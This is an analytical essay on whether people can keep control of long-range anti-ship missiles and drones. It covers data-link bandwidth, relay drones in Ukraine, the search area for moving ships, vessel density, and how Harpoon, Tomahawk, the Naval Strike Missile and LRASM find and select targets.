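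A working satellite link can replace most of a chain of relay drones. TechRadar's *No Starlink, no problem* reports a proposal to use relay aircraft to get around the speed limit on Ukraine's satellite terminals. Presumably a slow aircraft would keep the satellite connection and pass commands to faster drones. At sea, the same arrangement would need only one or two relays near the target, but it would fail if the satellite link did.

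### How little data a decision needs

Steering a weapon by video takes far more data than approving its target. CODE, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, planned for very poor links between groups of drones and their commander. In C4ISRNET's *To understand autonomous weapons think about electronic warfare* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre says CODE's developers could count on no more than 50 kilobits per second. He compares this to a 1990s modem and thinks it could carry about one snapshot of a military object every two seconds.

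Modern mesh radios are much faster. VietNamNet's *Trạm MESH Nga ẩn mình giữa lòng Kyiv* gives speeds from a few megabits per second to more than 70 for the Chinese modems on Russian drones. The table compares transmission times at CODE's rate, at 3 megabits per second and at 70, assuming a single link that carries nothing else.

| What the link carries | Size | 50 kbit/s | 3 Mbit/s | 70 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
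| One minute of video at 2 Mbit/s | 15 MB | 40 minutes | 40 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| One sharp picture | 200 kB | 32 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| One compressed picture | 20 kB | 3.2 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 0.002 seconds |
| A reply | 100 bytes | 0.02 seconds | Under 0.001 seconds | Under 0.001 seconds |

A yes-or-no decision fits in a single byte, so a 100-byte message also has room for the target's number, the time and a code that proves the order is genuine. A link of 50 kilobits per second is too slow for live video, but a person can still receive a picture and answer it within seconds.

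A long chain adds delay. If each of 13 relays waited for the whole compressed picture before sending it on, the picture would take about 45 seconds to cross all 14 links at CODE's rate. A destroyer at 30 knots would move about 700 metres in that time. Breaking the picture into small packets would shorten the delay, because a relay could forward the first packet while receiving the next.

Large attacks put more strain on the link and on the officers who review the pictures sent over it. A hundred weapons each sending one compressed picture over a shared 50-kilobit link would occupy it for more than five minutes. If each picture took 30 seconds to judge, ten officers would also need five minutes. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* reports that drone operators in Ukraine already face more engagements than they can meaningfully review, even where links survive. A working network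 therefore makes human approval possible but doesn't guarantee careful review.

### Relays in Ukraine

The best evidence that relays work in combat comes from Ukraine. In UNIAN's *Україна запускає дрони-ретранслятори в парі з ударними БПЛА*, Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, says the mass use of relays keeps radio links fairly stable. Some relays are converted bomber drones that carry radio equipment instead of munitions and stay in the air for hours. Another relay drone, the Saker Scout, adds more than 50 kilometres to other drones' range, according to its manufacturer.

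Russia has built longer relay chains since SpaceX cut off its unauthorised Starlink terminals. On 29 September 2026, Russian forces released footage of a jet-powered Geran-5 drone striking a business centre in Kyiv. Serhii Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian adviser who reported Starlink on Russian boats, says in the Kyiv Independent's *'Very difficult to defeat'* that a second drone, circling nearly 3 kilometres above, relayed the signal and filmed the attack. The strike succeeded despite jammers throughout the city.

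These chains are still short compared with Pacific distances. Militarnyi's *Russia Extends Drone Control Range to 175 km Using Mesh Networks* (2026) cites an estimate by KI Insights, a Kyiv research centre, that they work up to 150–175 kilometres from the last ground station. That is less than a tenth of 1,000 nautical miles, and the range depends on radio towers near the front and along the borders. There are no such towers in the open ocean.

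KI Insights attributes the limited reach of the Russian chains to the quality and delay of the video. The horizon is probably not the limit, because a single relay at 3,000 metres has line of sight to the surface for 226 kilometres. VietNamNet gives the delay as only 7–10 milliseconds per link, or at most 0.14 seconds over 14 links, so real networks are probably slower. A chain that carried only still pictures and replies might reach considerably further.

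Michael Bohnert, a researcher at RAND, told the Kyiv Independent that networks built for longer distances are easier to jam, and that more resilient ones need their nodes closer together. Some of the Chinese radios cost more than $8,000 each, which is a lot to add to a cheap drone.

### American networks and their failures

In November 2024 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the US military, chose companies for two software projects supporting Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap uncrewed systems (Breaking Defense, 2024). ORIENT was meant to keep those systems connected. Aalyria, one of its four companies, planned to join long-distance links to local mesh networks and keep them working at low data rates. The other project, Autonomous Collaborative Teaming, was meant to coordinate hundreds or thousands of drones. ASDNews' *DIU Selects Anduril to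 Enable Collaborative Autonomy for Replicator Systems* (2024) says Anduril's software would do this even without communications or satellite navigation.

The two projects show that the Pentagon was preparing both to preserve links and to operate without them. CODE had combined the two approaches earlier. Design World describes tests in which the aircraft began under a commander's supervision and continued their mission without live human direction when communications failed. A person can therefore be involved most of the time, with software still making decisions when the network fails.

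Results at sea in 2025 were poor. After its April tests, the Navy faulted Silvus radios and Viasat's network system. Viasat was also one of the ORIENT companies, but it is unclear whether the Navy was testing the same software. MarineLink does not describe the faults, so the episode is good evidence that these networks were unreliable but little evidence of how hard they would be to fix.

Drone boats have also failed in tests where nobody was attacking them, for reasons that had less to do with radio. In May 2025, more than a dozen failed during a Navy exercise off California, according to *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports* (Loizos, 2025). Two months later, Reuters reports, a boat stalled in another Navy test, and a second boat hit it while officials were trying to fix a software glitch.

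A US Army trial with the Pacific in mind went better. DRONELIFE describes flights by the 1st Multi-Domain Task Force in which one aircraft relayed control to another so that the second could land beyond the ground station's line of sight. The trial demonstrated one relay and a planned landing, which is much easier than guiding an attack on a fleet through a chain of relays.

### Near a defended ship

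A relay can make jamming less effective. If a weapon is 10 kilometres from a warship, a relay could fly directly behind it, 50 kilometres from the ship. At equal transmitting power, the ship's jamming would then be 16 times stronger at the weapon than the relay's signal. It would be 361 times stronger than the signal from an operator on the same line, 200 kilometres from the ship.

But the relay is then exposed to the ship. A warship's mast is higher than a weapon skimming the sea, so any relay with line of sight to the weapon until impact also has line of sight to the mast. The ship can detect the relay, jam it and fire at it. An air-defence missile travelling at 1 kilometre a second would cover 50 kilometres in less than a minute, while a cruise missile at 900 kilometres an hour needs more than two minutes to cross the last 32 kilometres. An attacker could send several cheap relays, and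 every missile the ship fired at them would be one fewer to fire at the weapons. Even so, the attacker could not count on the link surviving until impact.

The link may also come and go. The Modern War Institute warns that a weapon could regain its full permission to attack as soon as a lost connection briefly returns, and that an enemy could manipulate the reconnection. A safer design would require a stable link and a new order from a person before restoring that permission.

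The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues that the United States needs fully autonomous weapons to help defend Taiwan, because they can complete missions where communications are impossible. This argument is serious for the last few tens of kilometres around a well-defended fleet, but much weaker for the rest of the flight, because a person may be able to choose the target ship before the weapon enters the jammed zone.

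Relays are most useful for missions near a friendly coast. A relay 1,000 metres above Taiwan's shore has line of sight to the sea surface about 130 kilometres away, just enough to reach across the strait at its narrowest point. It would face heavy jamming, but defenders could replace it quickly. Relays also suit slow boats hunting transports or lone warships, because there is often time to wait for an operator's answer. They are least practical for a cruise missile crossing 1,000 nautical miles, because the whole chain of relays would have to be in position before launch. For that mission, a person would have to choose the target before launch or over a satellite link during the flight.

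## Moving ships and long flight times

Unlike a building, a ship can move after a person has chosen it as a target and launched a weapon at it. A destroyer travelling at 30 knots could be 15 nautical miles away in any direction after half an hour. (A nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres, a knot is one nautical mile an hour, and "miles" below means nautical miles.) The weapon has to find the ship again, and a longer flight means a larger area of sea to search, with more other vessels in it.

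### The area of uncertainty

The area of uncertainty is the region in which a ship may be, given the error and age of its last known position. If nobody knows the ship's course, that region is a circle around the last known position:

**r = e₀ + v × t**

**A = π × r²**

Here r is the radius, e₀ is the error in the originally measured position, v is the ship's top speed, t is the time since that measurement, and A is the area. The U.S. Naval Institute's *OTH Targeting* (1985) uses the same rule in a plan for attacking a ship 1,000 miles away, with an initial error of 100 miles.

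Suppose a weapon has to fly 300 miles to attack a 30-knot ship, and the position was exact at launch.

| Weapon | Flight time | Radius | Area of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile at 500 knots | 36 minutes | 18 miles | About 1,000 square miles |
| Drone at 100 knots | 3 hours | 90 miles | About 25,000 square miles |

The drone is five times slower, so the area the ship could have reached is 25 times larger, because that area grows with the square of the flight time. For scale, Bloomberg's *China Mounts Fresh Campaign to Encircle Taiwan With Patrols* (2026) reports that Chinese coast guard patrols east of the island covered 27,100 square miles, more than twice the size of Taiwan.

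These circles mark the farthest a ship could have travelled. A ship that averages 15 knots stays within half the radius and a quarter of the area. Land can also reduce the area where the ship could be. The Taiwan Strait is roughly 180 kilometres (97 nautical miles) wide, according to the maritime security company Dryad Global. The drone's circle is 180 nautical miles across, so if the ship started in mid-strait, about a third of the circle would fall outside the strait.

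### Why cheap, slow weapons need more search

A slow weapon has more sea to search and also searches it more slowly. Its search rate is its speed multiplied by the width of the strip its seeker covers. In a study of moving targets, the National Research Council's *Network-Centric Naval Forces* (2000) assumed that a complex sensor could detect a target about 10 miles away and a simple seeker only 1.5 miles away.

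With the better sensor, either weapon can scan a strip 20 miles wide. The missile searches 10,000 square miles an hour and could cover its circle in about six minutes. The drone searches 2,000 square miles an hour and, because its circle is larger, would need nearly 13 hours, about 125 times as long.

The ship keeps moving during the search. When the circle's radius is 90 miles and growing by 30 miles an hour, its area grows by about 17,000 square miles an hour, more than eight times as fast as the drone can search, so a lone drone would never catch up. The missile would catch up, because its circle initially grows by only 3,400 square miles an hour. With the simple seeker, however, it would search only 1,500 square miles an hour and would also fall behind.

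A weapon might still find the ship by chance. If the ship is equally likely to be anywhere in the circle, one straight pass through the middle with the better sensor would cover about two-thirds of the missile's area and 14 per cent of the drone's. The drone would therefore have a poor chance of finding the ship after a three-hour flight. A cheap airframe thus shifts much of the cost of an attack to the sensors and links needed to locate the target.

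### Five ways to shrink the search

Fresher cueing, meaning a more recent target position to fly to, helps a fast weapon proportionally more than a slow one. If the position is already 20 minutes old at launch, the area where the ship could be grows from about 1,000 to 2,500 square miles for the missile, but by less than a quarter for the drone. Long-range American anti-ship missiles are especially exposed to this problem because they outrange the sensors on the ships and aircraft that launch them, according to a text quoted on the blog Wash Park Prophet (2025). Their target positions therefore have to come from other sources.

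The 1985 plan dealt with the delay by first sending a radar drone to search the circle at 350 knots for two hours. The drone would switch on its radar only every 17 minutes to avoid detection. Crew in an aircraft outside the range of the enemy's missiles would study the radar images and send the drone to look closely at the most likely targets. The fleet would launch a Tomahawk cruise missile only after this search. People still choose the target under this plan, but they need a data link that works for hours.

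If a weapon receives the ship's new position during the flight, only the ship's movement after that update adds to the error. The table shows how much one update helps on the same 300-mile flight. In the last row, the update arrives when the weapon is 17 miles from the ship, roughly where a low-flying weapon comes within range of a warship's jammer.

| Last update | Missile: radius and area | Drone: radius and area |
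|---|---|---|
| At launch | 18 miles; 1,000 square miles | 90 miles; 25,000 square miles |
| 60 miles from the target | 3.6 miles; 41 square miles | 18 miles; 1,000 square miles |
| 17 miles from the target | 1 mile; 3 square miles | 5 miles; 82 square miles |

A drone that receives one update 60 miles out has to search as large an area as a missile that receives none. The weapon can receive the update without breaking radio silence, but the update has to give the ship's position accurately. A 1-mile error in that position adds only about 11 per cent to the missile's search area if the last update was at launch, but nearly quadruples the area if the last update was 17 miles out.

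The technology for updating missiles in flight is not new. Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history website, calls the American SLAM-ER the first modern missile that could receive updates in flight. In 2000 the National Research Council expected the satellite link planned for a new Tomahawk to support reports at least every nine seconds.

In *Missile Development Trade Studies to Accomplish Long Range Engagements*, Lockheed Martin engineers St. John and Hester concluded from simulations that a missile could hit moving targets at very long range without an in-flight update only if it had a long-range seeker. They modelled a land-attack missile at 8 to 18 kilometres, so their figures don't apply to the Pacific. The same problem exists there, though, because errors in the target's reported speed and direction grow throughout the flight. DARPA wanted its Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) to depend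 less on outside sensors and links. In the 2013 test described in DARPA's *Anti-Ship Missile Prototype Successfully Conducts First Solo Test Flight* (2013), the missile switched to autonomous guidance about halfway and found a moving target ship.

Several position reports on the same ship reveal its speed and heading, which rule out most of the circle where it could be. If the course is correct to within 10 degrees and the speed to within 3 knots, the missile has to search an ellipse of only about 18 square miles and the drone one of about 450. These figures hold only if the ship doesn't turn or change speed. The National Research Council assumed that a target that suspects it is being tracked will manoeuvre to cause the largest possible error in its predicted position, but must balance this against making progress. A transport bound for a Taiwanese beach has little room to manoeuvre, while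 an aircraft carrier in the Philippine Sea has much more.

A missile flying at 2,000 knots covers 300 miles in nine minutes, by which time the ship could be anywhere within an area of 64 square miles. Such missiles are expensive, though, and their speed leaves little time to search for the ship.

Several drones could search together. Nine flying side by side, 20 miles apart, would span the 180-mile circle. At the LUCAS drone's price of about $35,000, nine would cost $315,000, not including seekers able to see 10 miles. With the simple seeker, the line would need 60 drones. Both drone counts are minimums, because the circle keeps growing while the drones cross it. The drones must also share what they find, so searching together replaces a long link to an operator with many shorter links between drones.

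### What else the seeker can see

The acquisition basket is the area a seeker can see when it switches on, including everything there that the weapon could attack. The basket covers 314 square miles for a seeker that sees 10 miles in every direction, and 7 square miles for one that sees 1.5 miles. If either seeker looks only into a 90-degree sector ahead, its basket is a quarter as large.

A larger basket is more likely to contain the chosen ship, but it also takes in more ships that nobody chose. The weapon may still encounter many of those ships with a smaller basket, because it has to move the basket around the area of uncertainty until the seeker finds something.

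*Air-launched missile attacks on ships*, a RAND analysis (Nyland, 1979), found that confusion over which ship was which limited then-modern missiles' ability to sink ships more than defences against sea-skimming missiles did. Seekers have improved a great deal since then, but the number of ships around the target still matters.

None of the works cited here measures vessel density in the Taiwan Strait or the South China Sea, but satellite data allow a rough estimate. In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024) used radar images from 2017 to 2021 to count vessels, whether or not they broadcast on AIS. They detected about 63,300 vessels at any moment, a little under half of them fishing vessels. China's exclusive economic zone held nearly 30 per cent of the fishing vessels and about 21 per cent of the others, or about 16,000 in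 all. The zone covers 1 to 2 million square kilometres, depending on how disputed boundaries are drawn, which gives an average of 27 to 55 vessels per 1,000 square miles.

The same study gives a rough figure for vessel density in the open ocean. Its images covered more than 15 per cent of the ocean, where more than 75 per cent of industrial activity takes place. If the remaining quarter of the vessels were spread evenly over the other 85 per cent, there would be about 0.24 vessels per 1,000 square miles. In the Philippine Sea, density is higher than that in the shipping lanes and lower between them.

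For comparison, *Maritime Activities Observed Through Open-Access Positioning Data* (2025) reports an average of 4,061 vessels in the Baltic, of which only 774 were moving. Over about 420,000 square kilometres, that is roughly 5 moving vessels per 1,000 square miles.

| Waters | Vessels per 1,000 square miles | In a basket of 10-mile radius | In the missile's circle | In the drone's circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
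| Open ocean, average | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 6 |
| Baltic, moving vessels only | 6 | 2 | 6 | 160 |
| China's zone, average | 27–55 | 9–17 | 28–56 | 700–1,400 |
| Densest fishing ground, west of Korea | 137 | 43 | 140 | Not estimated |

The last row is based on the highest density of fishing vessels that Paolo and colleagues found, about 40 per 1,000 square kilometres. This is a useful upper figure for a crowded patch of sea, but a fishing ground is unlikely to stay that crowded over 25,000 square miles.

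Averages are a poor guide to what a single weapon will encounter, because half of all vessel activity took place in less than 3 per cent of the map's squares. One weapon may arrive over empty water and another in the middle of a fishing fleet. The radar images also miss many small boats. The Taipei Times (2025) reports that Taiwan alone has 13,146 small ships and 1,543 yachts, and that the government was planning to require AIS on most of them.

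War would also change the traffic in the Taiwan Strait. About a third of China's imports by sea and land passed through it in 2024, according to CSIS's *Troubled Straits*. Many merchant ships would leave or stay in port once fighting started, and an invasion fleet would bring in hundreds of other vessels.

### When finding the ship becomes choosing a ship

Target reacquisition is straightforward if the chosen ship is the only vessel in the area of uncertainty. If vessels are scattered at random, the chance of that is:

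**P = e⁻ⁿ**

Here e is about 2.718 and n is the average number of other vessels in an area of that size. The missile's circle in the open ocean contains an average of 0.24 other vessels, so the chosen ship would be alone about 79 per cent of the time. For the drone, the chance is well under 1 per cent. Both figures are too high because warships often sail with escorts.

The formula also shows how old a ship's position can be before other ships are too likely to be in the circle. For a 90 per cent chance that a 30-knot ship is alone, the position can be about 24 minutes old in the open ocean, but only about two minutes old at the average density of China's zone. A 500-knot missile covers the last 17 miles in about two minutes. If it receives an accurate update just before it enters the ship's jamming, the chosen ship will be alone in the circle between 84 and 91 per cent of the time. A drone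 would take ten minutes to cover the same distance, and the chance that the ship is alone would be between 1 and 11 per cent.

Other ships matter less if the seeker can tell them apart from the target. Suppose 40 other ships are in the area and the software rejects 80 per cent of them. Eight would still look like the target, so a weapon that attacked any matching ship would hit the right one only about one time in eight. To be right 90 per cent of the time, it would have to reject about 199 out of every 200. The National Research Council likewise found that a slight ability to recognise the target was essentially no help to a simple seeker. Even a seeker that can tell a warship from a ferry, which is itself difficult, may still have to choose among several similar warships.

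The council's worked example shows what a link has to deliver when other objects surround the target. It assumed a 40-knot target among objects about 900 metres apart. That spacing is much tighter than in any row of the table and more like that of a landing force off a beach.

| Weapon | New position needed | Maximum delay |
|---|---|---|
| Complex sensor that rejects 80% of other objects | Every 75 seconds | 5 seconds |
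| Simple seeker that cannot tell objects apart | Every 30 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| No seeker, lethal within about 60 metres | Every 5 seconds | 1 second |

With the simple seeker, the reports keep the radius of uncertainty to about 820 metres, slightly less than the typical distance to the next object. If the reports stop for a minute or two, the radius reaches that distance.

Reacquisition therefore becomes target selection in practice when a commander can foresee, at launch, that the weapon will probably encounter several ships it cannot distinguish from the chosen one. The commander has then chosen only an area and a description, and the software will choose the ship. A mix-up that was unlikely at launch is still only an error.

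US policy makes a similar distinction without giving a number. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) classifies a missile that locks on after launch as semi-autonomous if its crew relies on procedures that "maximize the probability" that only selected targets are in the basket when the seeker switches on. Those procedures can work over an empty stretch of ocean, but the highest achievable probability may be close to zero for the drone arriving three hours late in China's coastal waters.

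An operator can also select a specific group, such as the directive's example of "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels." Hitting an escort in that group is then no longer a mistake, but the group has to stay together. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a drone swarm sent to attack a formation of tanks that scatters in the 20 minutes before the swarm arrives, and argues that hunting the tanks individually could break the chain of human judgment. Ships can scatter too, and two 30-knot ships could be 36 miles apart when the missile arrived and 180 miles apart when the drone did. If the drone then attacked any destroyer it found, it would be attacking a type of ship, which does not count as a specific group under the directive.

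Gubrud (2015) rejects the distinction. He argues that a missile approaching an unknown ship has to compare its sensor readings with stored data and decide whether they match closely enough, regardless of what a person selected earlier. The threshold must be lower than certainty, or the missile would never hit anything. He would require a person to decide whenever software interprets a sensor reading as the selected target. He is responding to Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, who prefer to focus on the decision the person makes.

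Gubrud is right that the software makes a decision, but the consequences of a wrong one depend greatly on what other ships are nearby. A poor match will usually end in a miss if the destroyer is the only ship within 20 miles, but may sink a ferry if the destroyer is among 40 vessels. His remedy also needs a communications link in the last minutes of the attack, when the target ship's jamming is strongest.

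Even short flights have this problem near the coast. A 100-knot drone launched at a ship 25 kilometres away takes about eight minutes to arrive, by which time the ship could be anywhere in an area of 52 square miles that contains one to three other vessels on average. At that distance, though, a fibre-optic cable could let an operator watch the ship throughout the flight.

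## How anti-ship missiles find targets, from Harpoon to LRASM

Since the Second World War, navies have fired weapons that finish an attack without a data link. In 1945 the US Navy's Bat, a glide bomb with its own radar, became the first weapon of that kind to attack ships in combat, according to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank. Missiles now fly farther before they start searching for a target, and their seekers provide more information about the ships they detect. Better recognition makes a missile more likely to attack the target a person chose, but it also makes it practical to let software choose the target.

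AGARD's *Precision Terminal Guidance for Munitions* (1997), a NATO advisory report, divides a guided weapon's flight into phases. People plan the mission and load target data, then the weapon flies most of the way, its seeker acquires a target, and it homes in. At long range, success can depend critically on the data people load and on how accurately the weapon flies before its seeker switches on.

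The table compares four Western missiles on these points.

| Missile | What people supply | What the seeker senses | How it tells ships apart | Contact after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpoon, basic version | A bearing, with or without a range | Radar echoes | Mainly by position | None |
| Anti-ship Tomahawk | An estimated position and a search pattern | Radar echoes and the target's own radar signals | By position and type of radar | None |
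| Naval Strike Missile | A route and a description of the target | Infrared images | By appearance, down to ship class | None needed |
| LRASM | A target and its rough position | Radio signals and infrared images | By stored data on enemy ships; the details are secret | A data link, with longer reach in the newest version |

### Two ways to fire a Harpoon

Harpoon dates from the 1970s, and Boeing counts 30 allied countries that use its Block II version, which flies at least 67 miles. (Miles are again nautical.)

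A crew that knows the target ship's range and bearing can have Harpoon's radar switch on near the expected position. Switching on closer to the ship requires a more precise position but gives the enemy less opportunity to deceive the radar, according to the technical history *Boeing (McDonnell Douglas) AGM/RGM/UGM-84 Harpoon*. If the crew knows only the bearing, the radar searches from the start of the flight, up to 45 degrees to either side. In both cases the missile destroys itself if it finds no target.

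A missile launched on a bearing alone searches a much larger area, with many more other ships in it, than one launched at a known position. At 500 knots, a 67-mile flight takes eight minutes, in which a 30-knot ship can move 4 miles. If the position was accurate at launch, the crew can therefore confine the search to about 50 square miles. On a bearing-only launch, a radar with a 10-mile range would sweep a strip 14 miles wide, or about 950 square miles over the whole flight. At the average vessel density in China's coastal waters, the smaller area would contain one to three vessels besides the target, and the strip would contain 26 to 52.

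A radar echo shows that something large is there but not whose ship it is, so a bearing-only launch that is reasonable against a lone warship in empty water would be reckless in a shipping lane. The basic Harpoon has no data link, so nobody can stop it if a merchant ship sails into its path. A fatal test accident demonstrated this danger in 1988. The later Block II+ added a link that lets a crew update the target or abort the attack.

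### Why the anti-ship Tomahawk had a short career

The US Navy put a similar radar in the Tomahawk, a much longer-ranged missile, to threaten the Soviet fleet. Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2* explains that no sensor on the launching ship could find a target 250 miles away or update the missile in flight. Soviet forces used aircraft to do both, but American submarine doctrine ruled that out because submarines depended on staying hidden.

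The Navy instead combined reports from satellites, patrol aircraft and direction finders into a picture of ocean traffic, and sent it to the firing ship by satellite. When reports were intermittent, the Navy estimated each vessel's position from its last known course and speed. The crew then planned a flight path that would probably bring the missile within sight of the target but not of merchant ships. By the time the system was in service, the data usually reached the crew in less than an hour, down from several hours in the early 1970s.

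If a target's position was an hour old at launch and the missile flew for another half hour, a 30-knot ship could be anywhere within 45 miles of that position, an area of about 6,400 square miles. The Tomahawk flew a winding pattern to search this area, which cut its useful range from about 450 miles to 250. *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk* describes a search with two sensors, one detecting enemy radar signals and the other using the missile's own radar to lock on.

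Detecting ships' radar signals was meant to solve the identification problem. Warships carry radars that merchant ships do not, so a receiver set for the right signal could pick out the right ship. But the method failed if the target kept its radar off. Naval Gazing suggests that ships tend to switch on their radars when they detect an incoming missile, which would help the missile identify them, but only if they detected it in time.

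One of the few figures for how often such a missile might attack the wrong ship comes from a 1980s simulation. Of 139 missiles, 17 (12 per cent) hit the intended target, while the Navy had wanted 90 per cent to do so. Another 53 hit other enemy ships, eight hit neutral ships, and the remaining 61 presumably hit nothing. If the commander would have accepted any enemy warship as a target, the success rate rises to 50 per cent. About one hit in ten was on a neutral ship. The simulation modelled old technology, and its result depends on assumptions about traffic that Naval Gazing does not give. It is still useful evidence that a missile can be fairly good at finding warships but very bad at finding a particular one.

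Accounts differ on why the Navy withdrew the missile. The U.S. Naval Institute attributes the decision to the difficulty of identifying ships several hundred miles away and to how far a fast ship could move during the missile's flight. Naval Gazing adds that some people defended the weapon for its psychological effect on Soviet crews, and that the Navy quickly discarded it once the Cold War ended. These explanations are compatible, because a missile that might hit a neutral ship was easier to justify while there was a Soviet fleet to fight.

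### Recognising a ship by its infrared image

The Naval Strike Missile, from the Norwegian company Kongsberg, entered service with Norway's navy in 2012. Its seeker forms an infrared image, a picture made from heat. Because the seeker transmits nothing, a warship cannot detect it by listening for radar. The software can also compare the ship's outline in the image with stored descriptions. Thick cloud or fog can hide the target, a problem that radar seekers mostly avoid.

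Kongsberg (2023) says that before launching the air-launched version, people plan its route and enter criteria for recognising the target, which can be as specific as a ship's class. The seeker then finds, classifies and homes in on a ship that fits. According to Kongsberg's *2025 KDA missile Brochure* (2025), the missile aims at a precise point on each class of ship and flies more than 300 kilometres (162 nautical miles).

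At 500 knots, a flight of that length takes about 19 minutes. In that time, a 30-knot ship could move anywhere within an area of about 300 square miles, which would contain 8 to 16 other vessels at the average density of China's coastal waters. A seeker that reliably recognised the target's class would reject the fishing boats and freighters among them. But it could not tell ships of the same class apart by outline alone, and China has more than two dozen Type 052D destroyers. If the crew had selected that class and two of the destroyers were sailing together, the software would choose which one to attack.

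Kongsberg claims more than that. Gary Holst, a manager at the company, told Warrior Maven that the missile uses ship class to find its designated target within a group and "will attack only that target". This is plausible if only one ship of that class is present, but Holst was selling the missile and gave no error rate.

Slides from NDIA (2014), a US defence industry association, list several firings off California between 2006 and 2011 and six in Norway in 2012 and 2013. The Norwegian tests covered automatic target recognition and whether the missile avoided attacking in prohibited zones. The slides describe these tests as accomplished but give no results.

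American testing has been limited. According to the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, three flights in fiscal year 2021 showed that the missile could potentially hit ships beyond the horizon, but the Navy has not fully characterised this ability. The office stopped overseeing the missile's operational tests in July 2025, so it will not publish its own assessment of how well the missile works in realistic conditions.

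According to the same report, the missile needs no support from the firing ship after launch. This helps when an enemy is jamming communications, but it also means the attack can proceed without anyone in contact to approve it. The Joint Strike Missile, a closely related weapon for fighter aircraft, adds the Link 16 data link, and according to the 2014 slides, designers could fit the same link to the original missile. A link makes recall possible in principle, but the slides do not cover whether a pilot can cancel an attack.

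### The dispute over LRASM's first test

LRASM, the American Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, is the weapon critics most often cite as choosing its own targets. It carries a sensor for enemy radio and radar signals, an infrared sensor and a satellite navigation receiver that resists jamming. The signal sensor can detect a ship's radar from much further away than the infrared sensor can recognise its hull, so the two sensors suit different stages of the search.

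In the August 2013 test, a B-1 bomber released the missile off southern California, and a fighter followed it. DARPA says the missile flew a planned route for about half the flight, then found an unmanned 260-foot ship by itself and hit the desired spot with an inert warhead. Markoff (2014) gave a different account in the New York Times article *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill*, writing that the missile cut communication with its operators halfway and "decided which of three ships to attack".

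DARPA's account does not mention the other two ships, but the two accounts are compatible. A missile that flies past two ships and hits a third might be selecting a target itself, or it might be finding the one that people described to it before launch. The flight path would look the same either way, because the difference lies in what was stored in the missile's memory. Officials at DARPA and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, declined to explain how the missile decides, saying the information was classified. Paul Scharre, who led the group that wrote the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, thought it valid to ask whether the missile counted as one.

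The Week reported that US officials denied that LRASM was an autonomous weapon, but that experts disagreed. The developers' own labels have varied, so they don't settle the question. After the second test, in November 2013, Lockheed Martin (2013) called the missile autonomous and said it had identified the target with its own sensors, then verified it during the final approach. DARPA's later page, *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile*, calls it semi-autonomous. A Lockheed manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the final guidance was "man-in-the-loop", meaning that a person takes part.

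The Navy's description is more informative than any of these labels. NAVAIR's *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)*, from the command that buys naval aircraft and their weapons, says that semi-autonomous guidance lets the missile use less precise target information to pinpoint specific targets. BAE Systems, which makes the radio sensor, likewise says the guidance works with information about the target's location. On this account, LRASM performs target reacquisition, in which a person chooses a ship and the missile compensates for imprecise information about the ship's location.

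But imprecise information makes reacquisition harder. On the 300-mile flight at 500 knots in the previous section, an initial position error of 10 miles would enlarge the area of uncertainty from about 1,000 to 2,500 square miles. In China's coastal waters, the larger area would contain 67 to 135 other vessels on average. The missile could still pinpoint the chosen ship if it had a distinctive radar and was using it. If the ship were under emission control, the missile would have to rely mostly on its infrared sensor, at shorter range and possibly among several similar hulls.

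The official account is therefore a credible description of what the designers intended, and there is no public evidence that the Navy plans to fire LRASM without first choosing a target. But only test results could show how often the missile would hit the chosen ship in crowded water.

### What the official tests have found

The Navy and Air Force conducted six flight events from B-1 bombers in the 2018 fiscal year, four with one missile and two with a pair. DOT&E reported that the missile had hit a moving target ship "with limitations" and called that year's testing partially successful. It was also concerned about the computer simulations, because the programme had difficulty modelling the radio sensor correctly. The simulations matter because they have to cover the jamming, decoys and crowded seas that are hard to reproduce with live missiles. Inside Defense reported that a later assessment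 on the F/A-18 fighter was also judged partially successful, because of two missile hardware failures.

The Navy began using an improved version, LRASM 1.1, in November 2023, before formal operational tests began. Four of these missiles attacked a moving target in March 2024. DOT&E's *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1* concluded that LRASM 1.1 could hit its target in the benign conditions of that test. In July 2024 the Navy tried to measure the damage from a complete missile, but the instruments failed to collect the necessary data.

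A larger test followed in March 2025, when F/A-18s fired seven missiles at a moving target. DOT&E calls this scenario more realistic and more demanding than the earlier ones, but the results will appear only in a classified report. In its public report of March 2026, DOT&E still describes flight-test conditions so far as benign and says there is too little data to judge whether the missile is effective.

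None of these public summaries gives the number of other ships near the target or how often the missile rejected the wrong one. They are good evidence that LRASM can find and hit a moving ship on a test range, but equally weak evidence for the Navy's claim that it can pinpoint a specific ship and the critics' claim that it picks its own target.

### New links for long-range missiles

The next version, LRASM C-3, will have a longer range, a larger library of enemy ships and a data link that works beyond the horizon. The Navy planned to have it ready for early use between July and September 2026, but DOT&E reported in March that the test plan was still in draft. The War Zone's *Land Attack Capability Axed On AGM-158C LRASM Anti-Ship Missile* describes earlier delays and calls C-3 a bridge to a future hypersonic missile.

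DARPA began LRASM partly to reduce the missile's dependence on networks, but the Navy is now giving it a better data link. Longer range is a likely reason, because an updated target position is more useful on a longer flight. The design makes sense if the Navy expects to have contact for part of the flight and wants the missile to finish alone when contact ends.

The Navy is bringing back the anti-ship Tomahawk by fitting a new anti-ship seeker to the latest version of the missile. It conducted a quick assessment in mid-2025, but by March 2026 it had not yet written formal requirements for the weapon, and the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, had too little data to judge its effectiveness.

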